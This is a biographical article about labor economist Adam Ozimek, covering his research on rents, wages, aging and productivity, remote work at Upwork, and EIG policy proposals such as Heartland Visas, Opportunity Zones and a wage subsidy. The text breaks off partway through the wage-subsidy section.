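# Adam Ozimek: a labor economist's career and how he came to write about AI

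## Temple University, the Modeled Behavior blog and Moody's Analytics

Adam Ozimek is an American labor economist. Since March 2022 he has been chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy organization in Washington. In 2026 he published essays on artificial intelligence and jobs, and his EIG colleague Cardiff Garcia interviewed him about one of them for EIG's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026). He has spent most of his career on other subjects, mainly rents, wages, the Federal Reserve and the effects of an aging population.

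When Ozimek joined the Economic Innovation Group, it listed his earlier jobs in order but without dates. Most of the dates below come from bylines, so they show where he was working at a given time, not when he started or left.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| By August 2013, to at least January 2014 | Econsult Solutions, an economics consulting firm |
| By September 2014, to at least fall 2018 | Moody's Analytics, a forecasting and research company; senior economist by the end of 2017 |
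| After Moody's, until he joined EIG | Chief economist of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers |
| Since March 2022 | Chief economist of EIG |

Ozimek moved to Moody's in 2014. *Sticky Rents and the CPI for Owner-Occupied Housing* (Ozimek, 2014) still listed Econsult as his affiliation that January, and by September he was writing for Moody's journal.

### A dissertation about rent

Ozimek described his early career in the Mercatus Center's *Adam Ozimek on Inflation, Migration, and Productivity*, a podcast interview with the economist David Beckworth from fall 2018. The jobs open to him after college looked dull, so he started a master's degree to improve his data skills. Before finishing, he found work in real estate consulting, where he valued commercial property, built local house price indices and estimated damages for lawsuits. His colleagues with PhDs got the more interesting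 assignments, and he began a PhD himself at Temple University in Philadelphia while working full time. Temple University (2023) dates the degree to 2013.

In *Sticky Rents and the CPI for Owner-Occupied Housing*, Ozimek (2013) credited his employer, Richard Voith, with first asking him which rents the consumer price index (CPI) should count. Owner-occupied housing makes up about 24 percent of the index, more than any other component. Owners pay no rent, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the index, estimates the price of living in their homes from what tenants pay. It averages the rents of all tenants, including those who signed their leases long ago.

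Ozimek argued that the BLS should use "marginal" rents, meaning what a new tenant would pay today. One standard reason for using rents is opportunity cost, since an owner who stays in a house gives up the rent it could earn today. Rents agreed to two years earlier can differ from that amount because rents are "sticky". Leases fix them for long periods, and landlords tend to charge existing tenants less than new ones.

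He tested this on two new datasets. One held 397,137 leases on 81,842 apartments belonging to a large property company. In those records, the slowdown after the housing bubble appeared in marginal rents 26 months before it appeared in the official CPI measure, and marginal rents began to fall nine months before the official measure did. The other held 276,158 rental listings for single-family homes from 2000 to 2012, in a region that overlapped with one of the BLS's sampling areas. There the slowdown appeared only two months early, though the low point came 14 months early. The second comparison matches the official geography more closely, so the 26-month figure probably overstates how early the method detects a slowdown.

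Ozimek found that marginal rents forecast overall inflation better than average rents did, but he warned that this might largely be because marginal rents forecast the BLS's housing measure. He also conceded that the choice between marginal and average rents did not explain most of the gap between house prices and rents during the bubble.

The rent surge of 2021 and 2022 tested the idea again. *Disentangling Rent Index Differences*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, put annual rent inflation in the second quarter of 2022 at 11.88 percent for new tenants and 5.94 percent for all tenants, against 5.14 percent in the CPI. A columnist who cited the dissertation in Financial Advisor's *Have We Been Measuring Housing Inflation All Wrong* thought events had done a lot to support its argument. According to the Cleveland paper, specialists in price statistics generally prefer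 to count all tenants because they want the index to capture changes in purchasing power. That objection is strong for tenants, since many still pay rents set earlier, but it is weaker for the owners Ozimek was studying, because they pay no rent.

### Blogging, and the argument about demand

While he was consulting and studying, Ozimek began writing for Modeled Behavior, an economics blog that Karl Smith had started and that later ran at Forbes. He also took the blog's name as his Twitter handle. He told Beckworth that he enjoyed general commentary more than real estate, and he moved to Moody's to do more of it. His job there included writing for the company's free blog. He found subjects on social media by looking for people who were wrong about economics and checking their claims against data.

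After the recession of 2007–2009, economists disagreed about how far the United States was from full employment, a labor market in which nearly everyone who wants work at going wages can find it. The claim Ozimek disputed most often, held by some economists, was that much of the remaining joblessness was "structural", meaning that workers no longer matched the available jobs and more spending in the economy would not help. Ozimek, who placed himself on the center right and called himself a "supply sider", said the data had pushed him to conclude that weak demand explained most of it. It frustrated him that structural explanations spread much faster than explanations based on demand, and that when he rebutted one, people moved on to another. The idea that machines have made some workers unemployable is also a structural explanation, though he did not bring it up in the interview.

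### What employment rates say about wages

Ozimek and Sweet (2014), in *Piecing Together the U.S. Wage Puzzle*, applied this argument to the states. Unemployment had fallen from 10 percent to 5.9 percent, yet wages were growing by only about 2 percent a year. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had suggested "pent-up wage deflation" as a possible reason. Employers who had been unable to cut pay as much as they wanted in the recession might now be holding back raises to make up for it, and pay might jump once they had done so.

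If that were so, wages should already have been speeding up in the states that had passed full employment. Ozimek and his co-author, Ryan Sweet, estimated a full-employment unemployment rate for each state and compared it with the actual rate. The gap accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in wage growth between states, and about 1 percent of the differences in how much wage growth had picked up. Texas and Idaho were both at full employment by this measure, but wages were growing by 4.1 percent in Texas and 0.3 percent in Idaho. Ozimek and Sweet concluded that the unemployment rate did not capture a good deal of slack, such as people who had left the workforce but would come back for a job. The test was weak because only six states had passed full employment and the comparison covered a single year, and they acknowledged that the results might reflect noise. They left a better measure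 of slack to later work.

Four years later, in *Explaining the Wage Growth Mystery*, Ozimek (2018) proposed the prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, as a measure of the labor market. The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. Equitable Growth's *Just how tight is the U.S. labor market?* points out that the prime-age rate requires no judgment about who is likely to get a job.

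Ozimek also changed the wage measure, using the Employment Cost Index, which follows pay within narrowly defined jobs. Average hourly earnings are misleading in a recession because firms lay off their low-paid workers first. If a firm cuts everyone's pay by 5 percent and dismisses the lowest-paid fifth of its staff, its average wage can easily go up.

With both changes made, the mystery largely went away. Between 1994 and early 2018 the prime-age rate accounted for 86 percent of the variation in wage growth, and the unemployment rate for 61 percent. Each additional percentage point of prime-age employment went with about 0.3 points of extra wage growth. Ozimek then worked out how much room was left:

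| | Prime-age employment | Wage growth | Extra jobs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 79.2% | 2.9% | |
| Back to the 2007 peak | 80.2% | 3.2% | 1.3 million |
| Back to the 2000 peak | 81.8% | 3.7% | 3.3 million |

The extra jobs do not include those needed to keep up with population growth. He concluded that the Federal Reserve should raise interest rates more slowly than it planned.

Ozimek granted that this correlation, which comes from one stretch of history, could break down, but said the standard curve relating wages to unemployment had shifted many times as well. His better evidence is a forecast based only on the relationship from 1994 to 2006 and the actual path of employment. It predicted wage growth through the recession and recovery, ending at 2.8 percent when the true figure was 2.9.

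Others held that wages could not speed up while productivity growth, the rise over time in output per hour worked, stayed weak. Ozimek answered with an identity. Let *w* be the average wage, *p* output per worker and *S* the share of output that goes to labor. Then

$$w = S \times p, \qquad \%\Delta w \approx \%\Delta S + \%\Delta p$$

so wages can outrun productivity for as long as labor's share is rising. That share had been falling since the 1980s. Ozimek named automation, along with outsourcing and globalization, as a possible cause, and thought that a tight labor market might undo some of the damage. Productivity could also respond, because firms that cannot find workers have more reason to invest in labor-saving technology. On this account full employment brings automation on, where the structural stories have automation getting in the way of full employment. He called the effect plausible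 and left its size open.

Others were finding the same pattern. The Economic Policy Institute's *Predicting wage growth with measures of labor market slack* showed that the prime-age rate predicted wage growth after 2007, and noted that Ernie Tedeschi had reached a similar result in The New York Times with a rate adjusted for demographics. In *Wage growth and tight labor markets*, the blogger infoeqm recalled seeing such a chart from Ozimek about a year before one of Tedeschi's.

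Ozimek's paper *The Fed's Mistake*, which he described in the Mercatus Center interview, estimated how many more jobs there would have been if the Fed had waited longer to raise interest rates. When the Fed began raising rates in December 2015, unemployment was 5 percent and its officials believed the long-run level was 4.9 percent. They later lowered that estimate. Ozimek reasoned that if they had known the long-run level was lower, they would have waited until spring 2017 or even 2018 under their own rule. Using Moody's model of the economy, he found that the later start would have added between 500,000 and a million jobs. He stressed that the uncertainty was huge and that not all of his colleagues agreed.

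People told him that nobody could have known this at the time. He answered that he had been telling them so three years earlier, with data. The 2014 article partly supports him, since he and Sweet argued in it that the unemployment rate understated slack. But *The Fed's Mistake* faults the Fed for its estimate of the full-employment unemployment rate, which was 5.4 percent, and the 2014 article cited a slightly higher estimate from Moody's, 5.5 percent.

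### Population, aging and productivity

At Moody's, Ozimek also managed the company's US demographic forecasts, which use births, deaths and migration to project how many people of each age will live in a place. Other economists use these forecasts to predict things like the size of the workforce or the demand for housing.

Using data on US metropolitan areas from 1971 to 2016, he also found that faster population growth went with higher inflation. His explanation was that newcomers bid up the cost of housing because land is fixed and builders respond slowly. He and a co-author found that slower population growth went with fewer new firms, because new firms are the most likely to serve new customers.

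The largest of these projects, *Aging and the Productivity Puzzle* (Ozimek, DeAntonio and Zandi, 2018), began with two trends. Productivity had grown by about 1 percent a year since the recession, half its earlier postwar pace, and the share of workers aged 65 or older had risen from 3 to 6 percent over 15 years.

They began with 18 industries in each state. Where the senior share rose by one percentage point between 2005 and 2015, productivity ended up about 3.8 percent lower. That effect is too big to come from slow work by older employees alone, so they would have to be affecting their colleagues. At that rate, the full three-point rise would lower output per worker by more than 11 percent, but even if every worker over 65 produced nothing, the rise would lower it by only 3.1 percent.

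To look for that, the authors used payroll records from the company ADP, covering 914,627 people at firms with 20 to 500 employees. Among workers of the same age and in similar circumstances, pay was about 1 percent lower for each additional percentage point of coworkers over 65.

To explain this, Ozimek favored the "wise man" theory, in which older workers are valuable and firms with many of them suffer as they retire. Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, proposed the "albatross" theory, in which older workers hold their colleagues back. Tracking who left firms made it possible to test both theories. Wage growth picked up when older workers departed, which fits Zandi's theory, and Ozimek told Beckworth that his own had been wrong.

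They suspected that technology was the reason. A worker near retirement has little time left to benefit from learning a new system, so a firm with many such workers may not install one. In census survey data, the pay penalty was largest for people with graduate degrees and indistinguishable from zero for those who had not finished high school. This pattern fits their explanation because new technology tends to favor skilled workers, but they called the evidence only suggestive.

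They estimated that aging had taken 0.25 to 0.7 percentage points a year off productivity growth, and expected the drag to last for more than a decade. This range is somewhat doubtful because it relies on the larger of their estimates. When they followed changes in pay over three years, a one-point rise in the share of older coworkers lowered pay by about 0.09 percent, a twelfth of the effect in the simple comparison. At that rate, the whole three-point rise would have lowered pay by about a quarter of one percent in total. Changes over three years may miss slow effects, but the two results are far apart. They also reported that the effect in the state data lost statistical significance in some versions, and that they could not rule out a change in how firms divide their earnings.

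Later work has not settled the matter. The University of Oregon's *Study: Aging population could be a drag on economic growth* describes a 2023 paper that found each 10 percent increase in the share of people aged 60 and over cut growth in output per person by 5.5 percent. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *The New Economic Benefits of Older Workers* notes that many countries with aging workforces also have growing productivity. Ozimek and his co-authors knew of one explanation for that from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which is that firms automate where younger workers are scarce.

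When Beckworth asked whether more robots could make up for an older workforce, Ozimek said they definitely could. In 2018 he was concerned that firms were adopting new technology too slowly. He would not predict a boom or a slump from that, because he said forecasters who focus on a single force acting on productivity tend to predict it wrongly.

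## Research on remote work at Upwork

In May 2019 Ozimek left Moody's to become the first chief economist of Upwork, the freelance marketplace. Upwork (2019) reported a volume of more than 1.8 million projects a year, worth over $1.7 billion. His job was to lead the company's research and public data releases. He said the job attracted him because it offered so much detailed, real-time information about one labor market.

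Jobs on Upwork are remote, so the company stood to gain if more employers accepted remote work. Over the next three years, Ozimek, its chief economist, repeatedly found that they would. Some of this research uses public data that anyone can check. Much of the rest comes from Upwork's own surveys and records, and several of the reports end with advice that suited the company. Ozimek also worked remotely himself, and said in a 2020 interview hosted by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, that he loved it (*Remote Work and the Future of Cities*).

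### Jobs that could move abroad

His September 2019 report revisited a well-known forecast by Alan Blinder, an economist at Princeton. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Blinder sorted jobs by whether the worker has to be near the customer. A taxi driver or a surgeon does, but someone who enters data or writes code can send the work from anywhere with little loss of quality. Blinder found almost no correlation between how easily a job could move and the worker's education or pay.

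Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily their work could move offshore, on a scale that runs up to 100. Data entry and computer programming got 100, medical transcription 95 and billing clerks 90. Lawyers, judges and farmers scored 25 or below, which meant their work could not move at all. The scores give only an order, so the distance between 95 and 100 has no meaning. Blinder had wanted a mechanical measure, but the government's job descriptions did not separate talking to customers in person from talking to them by phone or email, so he relied largely on his own judgment. He estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs, depending on where he drew the line, were "potentially offshorable" or would be within a decade or two.

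Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched these scores to census data on job growth for 414 occupations. Over about ten years, the occupations that Blinder thought easiest to move offshore had grown neither faster nor slower than the others, whether or not Ozimek gave larger occupations more weight. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes the New York Times's count. Of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations, 15 had added jobs and 11 had cut them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next tier down had gained more than 1.5 million.

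People in the US had started doing this work in different places. The share of workers who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest scores. Ozimek suspected that many more people had moved to satellite offices or outside contractors.

Ozimek thought earlier researchers had asked which jobs people could do remotely and then considered only whether employers would move those jobs abroad. Employers had reasons to prefer Americans even when they could hire anywhere. Many clients value a shared language and culture, and US clients on Upwork hired more freelancers from the US than from any other country. Manufacturers had gone abroad largely to cut costs, but in skilled office work the quality of the worker matters more than cost.

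Ozimek called the original fear "techno-pessimism", which is somewhat unfair to Blinder. Blinder wrote that he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move abroad, that the number would surely be much smaller than the number that could, and that his horizon might be as long as twenty years. Ozimek also had no direct measure of jobs going abroad, and an occupation can send work overseas and still grow at home if demand for it rises fast enough. His comparison is still evidence against the popular version of the forecast, in which the exposed occupations would shrink by millions of jobs.

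The losses could still have been on their way, and Ozimek used Upwork's records to look for signs of them. Ozimek (2023), in *U.S. Remote Workers in a Global Economy*, compared pay on 2.1 million hourly contracts from 2020 and 2021, adjusting for the freelancer's ratings and experience and for 184 categories of work. His model explains the logarithm of hourly pay, and the coefficient for being in the US is 0.590, so the American premium is

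$$e^{0.590} - 1 \approx 0.80$$

or 80 percent. Among freelancers working for the same client it was 82 percent. Clients outside the US and Canada paid a premium of 61 percent, so a preference for one's own country cannot be the whole explanation. The premium was largest in sales and marketing and smallest in technical fields such as IT and engineering.

Americans' high rates would mean little if clients rarely hired them. Ozimek found that US clients were 51 percent more likely to hire an American than an otherwise similar foreign freelancer, and that foreign clients were slightly more likely to. But his model holds the bid constant, so it compares an American with a foreigner who asks for the same rate. It doesn't show how often Americans win work at the higher rates they usually charge. The economist Agostina Brinatti and co-authors found less reassuring evidence for Americans on a global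 remote marketplace. Pay there closely follows the average income of the worker's country, even after accounting for differences in workers and occupations, and it responds strongly when foreign competitors' wages change. This suggests that part of the American premium reflects what people can earn at home.

### The 2020 survey

When the pandemic began, Ozimek joined five researchers then at MIT, including Erik Brynjolfsson, John Horton and Daniel Rock, to measure how many people had started working from home. Rock also helped develop a measure of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help complete in half the time or less. The working paper on remote work carries a notice that at least one author had disclosed a relevant financial relationship, but the notice doesn't include names. Upwork employed Ozimek and had described Horton as an adviser in 2019.

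Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Remote Work*, used Google Consumer Surveys, a cheap tool for putting short questions to large samples. They collected 25,000 responses in the first days of April 2020 and 25,001 in early May. Each person answered a single question, which in April was "Have you started to work from home in the last 4 weeks?" and in May covered the last two months. In May, 13,937 people gave an answer that implied they had held a job before the pandemic. Their main answers were:

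| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Still commuting | 37.1% |
| Used to commute, now working from home | 35.2% |
| Already worked from home and still did | 15.0% |
| Recently laid off or furloughed | 10.1% |

About half were therefore working from home. The April results were similar, which suggests that most of the switch happened within weeks. The share of people who switched was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of managers and professionals in a state's workforce.

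The estimated share of people working from home is less certain than one would expect from the sample size. Another research team had estimated that people could do only 37 percent of US jobs from home. The 15 percent who said they already worked from home is also almost three times the census figure for 2019. The authors thought respondents were unsure what the question meant. In the Manhattan Institute interview, Ozimek similarly said that working from home is a matter of degree, and he put the share before the pandemic anywhere from 5 to 15 percent.

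In a later draft, Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues (2021) added 16,278 responses from that summer. The share who had switched to working from home fell by 8 percentage points between May and July, from about 35 percent. They also raised the possibility, which Ozimek had played down in his 2019 report, that employers were now more likely to send remote tasks abroad because distance mattered less.

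### Why he expected remote work to last

Ozimek thought the early results understated what remote work could do. In a survey he ran for Upwork, a third of 500 hiring managers said productivity had risen, and a smaller share said it had fallen. He found this impressive for an experiment nobody had prepared for. He also expected people to sort themselves by where they worked best. If remote work doubled the output of half the workforce and halved the output of the other half, average output would be 1.25 times what it was before, and it would rise to 1.5 times once the second group returned to the office. Firms would also need time to reorganize, as factories had after electricity arrived.

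He knew this sounded like hype, and told his interviewer that he was "not a techno Utopian" and had never predicted that automation and machine learning would put everyone out of work. He said productivity growth had been low for two decades, which did not fit the idea that smart machines were transforming the economy, but he regarded remote work as an exception.

Ozimek (2020) based his forecast of remote work on managers' plans. For *Future Workforce Report*, he surveyed 1,000 hiring managers that fall and winter. They said 12.3 percent of their teams had been fully remote before the pandemic and 41.8 percent were fully remote at the time of the survey, and they expected the share to be 22.9 percent in five years. Ozimek applied the expected increase of 10.6 points from the pre-pandemic share to total employment of 158.8 million and forecast 16.8 million additional remote workers by 2025.

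Upwork had a clear interest in this research. The same report found that managers who planned for more remote staff were more likely to hire freelancers, and argued that demand for remote freelancers would therefore grow. Upwork's *Safety In Remote Work* estimated that being able to work remotely had cut the risk of job loss by 65 to 70 percent, and added that businesses hiring remotely had not reduced their spending.

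### Plans to move house

Ozimek cared most about how remote work might change where people live and work. High-paying jobs had clustered in a few cities that allowed little new housing, so landowners captured much of the gain. He reasoned that if people could do those jobs from elsewhere, housing prices in the expensive cities would fall and struggling places would have a chance to grow. He had worried about population loss since his demographic work at Moody's, and he thought economists underestimated the damage it did.

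For *Remote Workers on the Move*, Ozimek (2020) asked more than 20,000 people in October 2020 whether remote work had led them to plan a move out of their area. In the main survey, 11.5 percent of households said yes: 6.5 percent cited the greater ability to work from home, 2.5 percent cited someone else in the household, and 2.5 percent cited better prospects of finding remote work. The size of this figure surprised him, according to The Express Tribune's *Up to 23 million people in US could move*, and he commissioned two smaller surveys to check it. They gave 6.9 and 7.9 percent.

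Ozimek calculated that 6.9 to 11.5 percent represented 14 to 23 million people planning to move. In a normal year, 3.6 percent of Americans moved to another county or state, so if the planned moves came on top of the usual ones, migration would reach three to four times its normal rate. This assumes that people carry out their plans quickly and that few of them would have moved anyway.

Among residents of major cities, 20.6 percent planned to leave. Just over half of all planned moves were to homes at least 10 percent cheaper, and 41.5 percent were to places more than four hours away. Ozimek advised businesses to allow full-time remote work, because people living that far away could not realistically come into the office twice a week. His advice follows from the survey, though it also suited Upwork's business interests.

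Ozimek (2022), in *The New Geography of Remote Work*, repeated the survey with over 23,000 people shortly before he left for EIG. He found that 2.4 percent had moved because of remote work, an estimated 4.9 million people, and that 9.3 percent, or 18.9 million, planned to. He compared the 9.3 percent with 6.1 percent in October 2020, which is below the range he had published at the time. The 6.1 percent apparently comes from the smaller survey, whose total of 7.9 percent included the 1.8 percent he estimated had already moved.

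Other economists thought most people were moving only as far as the suburbs, because they still had to visit the office. Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom called this the "donut effect". Ozimek agreed that the pattern existed but said the donut could be huge. Around New York, house prices were rising faster in distant places such as the Poconos than in the nearer suburbs. He expected more people to move farther away as they grew confident that they could find another remote job after their first.

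### How the forecasts turned out

Most of these forecasts can be checked against the census data used in *Work from Home and Migration*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026).

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fully remote share rises from 12.3% to 22.9% by 2025 | 5.3% in 2019, 17.6% in 2021, above 13% through 2024 and stable into 2026 |
| Migration reaches three to four times its normal rate | 12% above its 2019 rate on average in 2021–2024 |
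| Moves because of remote work keep growing | Migration between metropolitan areas jumped in 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 and 2024 but stayed above its 2019 rate |

The forecast that remote work would last was right. The managers started from a much higher figure than the census did, which makes their 22.9 percent look far too high, so comparing the increases is fairer. They expected a rise of 10.6 percentage points, and the census shows about 8.

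Ozimek's migration forecast was far too high. He predicted that moves would triple, but Bick and colleagues found a rise of only 12 percent. They counted moves between metropolitan areas, while his baseline was moves between counties or states, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. His own follow-up had also found that only 4.9 million people had moved after more than a year, although 14 to 23 million had supposedly been planning to.

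He was right that remote work makes people more mobile. Bick and colleagues found that people who work from home are 40 to 50 percent more likely to move than similar commuters. To see how much this mattered overall, they wrote the migration rate *m* in year *t* as an average over commuters (*c*) and people working from home (*w*), with *θ* for each group's share of workers:

$$m_t = \theta_{c,t}\,m_{c,t} + \theta_{w,t}\,m_{w,t}$$

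They then held the shares of remote and other workers at their 2019 values and let each group's migration rate change as it actually did. Under those conditions, migration would have risen by 5.7 percent instead of 12.2 percent, so the growth of remote work accounts for about half of the increase. Since fewer than 3 percent of workers moved between metropolitan areas in 2019, this effect adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the annual migration rate.

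In July 2020, Ozimek said that places like San Francisco and New York would not necessarily empty out, and that the main effect would be on prices. That October he told Axios, for *Americans are moving out of dense, costly cities* (2020), that expensive cities would "suffer from this exodus". The more cautious July forecast has been more accurate. Remote workers did move to cheaper cities, and places where remote work grew most lost more people to other areas. But in Bick and colleagues' long-run model, the largest cities lost only 0.8 percent of their population, and their rents fell.

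## Immigration, dynamism and wage subsidies at the Economic Innovation Group

In 2019, three years before he joined the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), Ozimek was the lead author of its paper *From Managing Decline to Building the Future*. He was still at Moody's and wrote it with Kenan Fikri and John Lettieri of EIG. *From Managing Decline to Building the Future* addresses the population loss he had followed in his demographic forecasts, and proposes a Heartland Visa for skilled immigrants who settle in places with weak population growth.

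### Population loss as a cause of decline

Over the previous decade Japan's population had fallen by 1 percent and its population aged 25 to 54 by 4.4 percent. The authors found that 41 percent of US counties, home to 38 million people, had declined at a similar rate. Economists had often seen such losses as a symptom of a weak local economy, or as a useful adjustment in which people leave for better jobs. Ozimek argued that the losses also weakened local economies.

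One reason is that houses last longer than the demand for them. When people leave, prices can fall below the cost of building or renovating, leaving homes empty. Across counties, each one-point drop in annual population growth was associated with a vacancy rate 1.9 points higher, and population loss had four times as much effect on vacancy as population growth. A shrinking town also has fewer taxpayers to pay for the same pensions and water pipes. It gets fewer new firms too, as Ozimek had already found at Moody's.

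Cause and effect are hard to separate here because a weak economy also drives people out. The paper therefore used differences in natural amenities, such as climate, which attract residents whatever the state of the local economy. It found that a one-point fall in annual population growth lowered a county's startup rate by 2 to 3 points, compared with about one point in the simple comparison. The method works only if these amenities affect startups solely by attracting residents. Founders also like good weather, so the larger estimate may be too high.

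The authors accepted that a skilled immigrant probably adds more to national productivity in San Francisco than in Akron, Ohio. But housing in San Francisco is so scarce that a newcomer tends to push someone else out, while a newcomer to Akron fills a vacant home.

### How a Heartland Visa would work

The 2019 report gave only principles. Lettieri (2024), in *Heartland Visas*, a primer he wrote with Connor O'Brien and Ozimek, supplied the details:

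1. A county qualifies if its total population and its population aged 25 to 54 each grew by less than 0.5 percent between 2010 and 2020, and its median home value is below the national median. Counties whose population peaked before 1980 can have total growth of up to 5 percent. About 1,700 counties with 58 million people meet these tests.
2. Qualifying counties decide whether to take part. Those that do form a region with others in their state, or across several states.
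3. Each region gets a quarterly quota of visas based on its population. Applicants choose a region, and the government ranks them mainly by the salaries in their job offers. Younger applicants, people who studied nearby and remote workers who bring their jobs with them get extra points.
4. The visa lasts three years, and holders can renew it once. They must live in the region, but they can change employers, start a business or commute to a job elsewhere, as long as they keep earning at least the amount that qualified them.
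5. Holders whose average earnings reach the 75th percentile for their age group can apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship. After that they can live anywhere in the country.

The 2019 version required immigrants to live and work in the area. Remote work, which Ozimek had since studied at Upwork, made it unnecessary to require that they work there. A remote worker brings spending and taxes to a town without competing for its jobs.

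Ranking people by pay also means officials don't have to decide which occupations are short of workers. Ozimek, O'Brien and Lettieri (2025) applied the same reasoning to all skilled immigration in *Exceptional by Design*, arguing that nobody can measure labor shortages well enough to base visas on them.

Lettieri and his co-authors wanted at least 100,000 visas a year, equal to 0.17 percent of the eligible counties' population. Over a decade, a million visa holders would replace half of the two million people those counties lost in the 2010s, not counting family members or anyone who leaves.

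Congress has considered smaller versions. President Biden's 2021 immigration bill included a pilot of 10,000 visas. In December 2024 Senators Todd Young and Joe Manchin introduced a bill for 50,000 a year, not counting spouses and dependents. According to the Economic Innovation Group (2025), the Department of Homeland Security would have chosen counties with a combined population of about 25 million. Those counties would have received immigrants equal to 0.2 percent of their population each year, slightly more for their size than under EIG's own minimum.

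### Whether the immigrants would stay

Critics doubt that the government could keep visa holders in the chosen places, or that they would stay once they were free to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Place-Based Visas* (2024) points out that the benefits to struggling areas would shrink if visa holders moved to richer ones.

EIG replies mainly by pointing to Canada, where provinces nominate immigrants who intend to settle in them. Of the immigrants who arrived this way between 2002 and 2014, 84 percent were still in the same province in 2014, though Canada did not enforce residence. Some had only just arrived, so the primer's later figure, an average of 85 percent remaining after five years, is more useful.

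The rate varied widely by province. It was 57 percent in Newfoundland and Labrador and 27 percent in Prince Edward Island, and small, remote provinces like these may be a better guide to many of the eligible counties than the average. The rate also counts people who leave a small town for the largest city in the province as having stayed.

There is some American evidence too. Foreign doctors who train in the US on a J-1 visa can avoid having to return home by working for three years in an area short of doctors. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the states that kept track, 40 percent were working at the same location five years after that commitment ended. The share who stayed in the community may be higher, since a doctor who changed employers within the same town would count as having left.

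The columnist Noah Smith first opposed heartland visas because tying immigrants to a place seemed authoritarian. In BloombergQuint's *Why I Changed My Mind About Heartland Worker Visas* (2021), he explained that Canada's rules had changed his mind, because immigrants there can move freely once they have permanent residency. He thought the country would be no worse off if someone spent a few years in Youngstown, Ohio, and then left for New York. That is a good answer for the country, but Ozimek's argument is about places like Youngstown, which would still lose a resident.

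The proposal could still help the eligible counties even if every visa holder left when their visa ended. With 100,000 visas a year and stays of six years, about 600,000 visa holders would be living in those counties at any time, or 1 percent of the local population. The counties would have more people for as long as the program ran, but fewer of the lasting ties and businesses that EIG hopes for.

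### Chief economist, and the case for dynamism

Ozimek joined EIG's economic advisory board in November 2019, while he was at Upwork, and contributed to its work on relief for small businesses in the first year of the pandemic. On March 14, 2022, he became EIG's first chief economist. In a published conversation with Lettieri, EIG's chief executive, he said he wanted his policy work to have an impact and had seen EIG develop good proposals and win support for them. He also thought both political parties were turning against economic dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow and close and workers move between jobs and places.

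Ozimek told the Economic Innovation Group that dynamism, usually defended as good for growth, also helps workers directly by giving them other employers to go to. A worker with a second offer can ask for a raise or leave, while one in a town with a single large employer and few new firms has to accept what that employer pays. He expected this argument to appeal to the left. He told conservatives that protecting existing companies was "pro-business" but not "pro-market", and that towns with closed factories had suffered because too few new firms had replaced the old ones.

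His business had influenced his thinking about population. He co-owns Decades, an arcade, bowling alley and restaurant in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the population is growing at close to the national average. He said that starting it would have been much harder in the parts of the state that are losing people, and that he would not have tried in many of them.

Dynamism also hurts some workers, because it includes firms closing and people losing their jobs. Ozimek's answer depends on new employers appearing where the old ones closed. The 2024 primer uses the example of Raleigh, North Carolina, which was among the areas most exposed to competition from China. Raleigh lost 35 percent of its manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2010, yet its household incomes are now in the top tenth of metropolitan areas. The primer attributes the recovery to Raleigh's educated workforce, including many skilled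 immigrants. But Raleigh had those people before the factories closed, so its recovery does not show that a town without them could catch up by bringing them in later.

When Ozimek joined EIG, his immediate worry was still full employment, which he said the country had not really had since the early 2000s. Inflation was high, and he warned that the Federal Reserve might have to cause a downturn to reduce it. He wanted to ease prices through more domestic energy production and a larger workforce instead. In July 2023 he published *The Simple Mistake That Almost Triggered a Recession* in The Atlantic, which Temple University described as explaining how the US might have averted a recession.

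### Housing in Opportunity Zones

EIG had long promoted Opportunity Zones, a program in the 2017 tax law that gives a capital gains tax break to people who invest in certain low-income neighborhoods. In *The Impact of Opportunity Zones on Housing Supply* (2025), Glasner, Ozimek and Lettieri tested whether the program had led to more homes. They used Postal Service records of occupied and vacant addresses in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. They estimated the effect mainly with difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the number of addresses in tracts outside the program from the change in the zones.

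They found that the program added 313,000 addresses between the third quarters of 2019 and 2024. According to Economic Innovation Group's *Opportunity Zones*, that roughly doubled the number of new homes in these neighborhoods. An update from the Economic Innovation Group (2026) raised the estimate to 47.5 extra addresses per tract by early 2025, or 416,290 across all 8,764 zones. The total grew by a third in only two more quarters, so some of the increase probably comes from changes in the estimate rather than new building.

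The method works only if the zones would otherwise have followed the same path as the other tracts. But state governors picked the zones, and some may have picked places where developers already had plans. Much of the raw gap in construction between zones and other eligible tracts disappears after accounting for projects already in planning. A difference-in-differences estimate removes permanent differences between neighborhoods, but a building boom that was already on its way would still distort it. An address count also does not distinguish between new homes that went to existing residents and those that went to newcomers.

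### The wage subsidy

*The American Worker* (Ozimek, Lettieri and Glasner, 2024) disputed the bleak picture of working America given by politicians and pundits. *How to end low-wage work forever* (Glasner and Ozimek, 2025) focused on people who had missed out, including the roughly 21 million workers who earned less than $16 an hour and the 14 percent of men aged 25 to 54 who had no job. Ozimek had argued at Moody's that a tight labor market would raise pay and draw people back into work. He and Ben Glasner, an economist at EIG, wanted to reproduce those conditions for the lowest-paid workers with a wage subsidy, a government payment that tops up hourly pay. The economist Edmund Phelps had proposed one in 1994.

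Their target wage is 80 percent of the national median for hourly workers. The median was $20 in 2024, so the target is $16. The government pays 80 percent of the difference between that and the employer's wage *w*:

$$s(w) = 0.8 \times (16 - w), \qquad 7.25 \le w < 16$$

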